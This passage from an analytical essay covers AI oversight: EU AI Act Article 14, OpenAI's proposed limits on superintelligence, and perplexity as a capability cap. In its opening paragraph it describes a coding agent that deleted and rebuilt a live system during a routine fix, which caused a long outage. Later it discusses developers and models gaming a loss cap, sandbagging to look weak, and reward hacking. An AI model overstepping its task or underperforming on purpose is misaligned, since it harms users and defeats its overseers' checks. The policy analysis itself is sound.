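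The formula for harm before a stop has the same weakness, because it assumes that harm builds up gradually. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the whole live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A quick reaction couldn't have prevented much of the outage, but denying the agent permission to delete live systems would have. The case also shows that a reversible action can still do serious harm. Some actions, such as sending private data to a stranger, can't be undone even though they leave every file intact.

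Limits, monitors and backups therefore look adequate where each action can do only modest harm and the total is easy to cap. They are much less reassuring where one action could be catastrophic, or where an agent could deliberately get past the monitor. Somebody also has to connect the limits. Knight had not connected a limit that would have worked, even though a rule required something like it.

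### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias may partly explain why the testers approved dangerous commands.

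Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for sampling and automated monitors. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

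These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes its other changes.

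Many agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends on their intended use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that maintains a company's website probably wouldn't, even if it could delete the site. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that companies build to work largely without people.

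A stop button is not enough on its own. Knight could have disconnected its servers at any time during those 45 minutes, but its staff didn't know what was wrong or when they were supposed to disconnect them. The postponement gives the EU's standards bodies more time to explain how providers can comply. For fast systems, these bodies could ask for automatic limits as well as a stop button.

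## A proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on the ability of AI models on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for laboratories to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

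Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals are what its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. They add that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, to its competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside body to verify any of this.

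In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when it has demonstrated enough, but too harsh if laboratories write down in advance what they must demonstrate before a limit moves.

A limit also needs a scale, and Altman and Brockman point to perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Under that plan, developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

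### What perplexity measures

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods in AI harness the intelligence that this stage produces. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. The quantity in the outer brackets is called the loss, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both are better.

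Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% to the right token at three positions. The product of these probabilities is 0.1, so the loss is ln(10) / 3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is the cube root of 10, or 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens. If a model's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its perplexity falls from about 1.65 to 1.49, and the probability it typically assigns to the right token rises from 61% to 67%.

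Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can store a token in fewer bits when the model gives it a higher probability. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10, so using the model with the lower loss could make the same compressed file 23% smaller.

These numbers can be compared only if they are measured on the same text. Computer code is full of repeated names and brackets, so a model can have a much lower perplexity on code than on poetry without being any better at programming. The text must also be absent from the training data, so OpenAI uses part of its private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation between OpenAI staff, quotes their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

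The way the text is split into tokens has to stay the same too. If a model has an average loss of 0.76 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 760. If a new tokenizer, the program that splits the text, merges common pairs and produces 900 tokens, an equally good prediction of the whole passage has a loss of 760 / 900, or 0.84 per token. A cap that forbade losses below 0.80 would prohibit the model with the first tokenizer but allow it with the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

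OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a concern mentioned in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o was a bigger improvement than it looks on the chart.

### Where the human level lies

Language models overtook people on this measure years ago. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran two experiments on how well people predict the next token of text from the web. In one, people guessed the token and the researchers counted correct guesses. In the other, people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and the researchers used their answers to estimate a human perplexity. People did worse in both experiments than GPT-3 Ada, the smallest of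 OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

The test is unnatural for people. They don't think in tokens and have no practice assigning probabilities to tens of thousands of possible continuations. More training would probably have raised their scores. Low loss also depends partly on knowledge that few people need, such as how often writers choose "however" over "but". A person can follow an argument without being able to guess its exact wording.

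Perplexity is an awkward basis for a limit stated "relative to people", because Ada was already superhuman at predicting text but couldn't do an office job. If laboratories had agreed in 2020 that models mustn't predict text better than people, they would have banned a model that was hardly any use. A limit of "twice as good as people" would have no clear meaning either, because halving perplexity doesn't mean doubling intelligence.

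The human level on OpenAI's test text seems to be unknown. It would depend on which people were tested, because a programmer who had worked on that codebase for years would predict it far better than a stranger. In practice, a perplexity limit would therefore compare new models with older ones, and someone would have to argue separately that a given loss corresponds to a tolerable lead over people.

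### The fall in loss since 2022

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses OpenAI disclosed, and The Rupture Brief gives the one for GPT-4o. The other columns follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
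| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences look tiny for models so far apart in ability. Much of the text is easy for any model to predict, so improving on the few hard tokens barely changes the average, even though those tokens may be the ones that require reasoning.

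METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had disclosed, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one. Under standard scaling laws, each further fall in loss takes a larger increase in computing power, so progress should have slowed.

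In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in roughly those terms. The data fit this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a gap of nearly three years. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is spread over the whole period since GPT-4, it comes to about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's earlier rate but about a quarter of the recent one.

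Both explanations could be partly right, and next year's models should help distinguish between them. The decline should soon slow if OpenAI was catching up, but stay fast or get faster if AI is speeding up the research. Either way, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is right that the data count against the common belief that pretraining had plateaued.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test of code without making them better at other things. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that this mattered little for 19 open-weight models, whose losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. Nobody outside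 OpenAI can run the same check on its models.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve, also falling over time, and an offer to work with other laboratories on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But each company measures loss on its own code, so the two curves don't show which company is ahead.

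Kaplan mainly objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, and loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that a later model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss.

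Frontier models' scores on Epoch's index have been rising by 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about 16 months of progress. The gap is even clearer in METR's time horizons. On METR's revised tasks, o3 had a horizon of about two hours, 35 times as long as GPT-4's. A cap just under GPT-4o's loss would have allowed all of these gains.

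He also argues that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories that reached it towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward cheating, such as the reward hacks that METR's staff look for. The cap could therefore speed up this riskier stage of training while slowing pretraining, which is better understood.

In Ivanov's study, scores for open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 rose by 6.9 points a year when loss was held constant. This was 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The reduction could be much smaller, because the companies in the study weren't under a cap and had no particular reason to shift their effort away from pretraining.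 OpenAI improved its models greatly between 2023 and late 2025, and hardly any of the improvement came from lower loss.

Companies could also game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this at once, but a strange tokenizer or a change in the training objective would be harder to classify as cheating.

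Even so, Larsen and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, would welcome the cap. They think there are better ways to slow development, but that an imperfect standard could be amended once it existed. They also think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. They worry more about overhang, the better training methods that companies would discover during a pause but not yet use. If the cap were lifted or someone broke it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the cap. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs.

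### From a measure to a limit

A measure that describes progress well can fail as a limit, because developers under a cap want their models to look weak rather than strong. Keeping the test text secret stops a company from training on the answers, but the company can still lower its score without knowing the questions by making the model slightly worse at some kind of text in a way that it can later undo. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and give the model some extra training to see whether hidden ability appears. This requires access that companies rarely give outsiders.

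Comparability also matters more for a limit than for a description of OpenAI's progress, which only requires OpenAI to measure all its models in the same way. A common limit requires every company to measure loss on the same text and in the same unit. Otherwise, a limit of 0.75 will be strict for one company and lenient for another. Small errors matter more too, because the range in which OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities is 0.02 wide, about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A small test set may not be precise enough to tell one end of that range from the other.

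Choosing the number for the limit would also be difficult. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is detached from evaluations people can act on, and that its floor is unknown because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say that groundbreaking mathematics arrived at about 0.76, but only because it has already happened. Without a way to predict what a model at 0.70 could do, setting the limit there would mean guessing where danger begins.

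As a limit, loss has the advantage that developers can measure it while a model is still training. They can stop a run as it approaches the agreed value, and they can usually predict roughly where it will end up before it starts. They can measure a time horizon only on a finished agent, after weeks of testing, and by then someone could steal the model. Loss also reflects better algorithms, not just bigger training runs. For this reason, a METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it much better than a cap on computing power, since more efficient use of computing power seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

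This makes loss more useful as a trigger than as a ceiling. A laboratory could agree to pause a run at a set loss and let outside evaluators test the model before resuming training. Reinforcement learning would need separate triggers based on what the finished agent can do, because loss doesn't change then. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan proposes placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, which would help with both kinds of check and help prevent gaming.

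A limit on loss would not restrict how many agents run, how fast they work or what they may access. A company at the cap could buy ten times as many chips and run ten times as many instances of the same model, or give every instance the password to its payment system. A cap on one model's ability would therefore limit only part of AI's lead over people. Ank's proposal had the opposite gap, because it limited speed and number but not how clever each agent could be.
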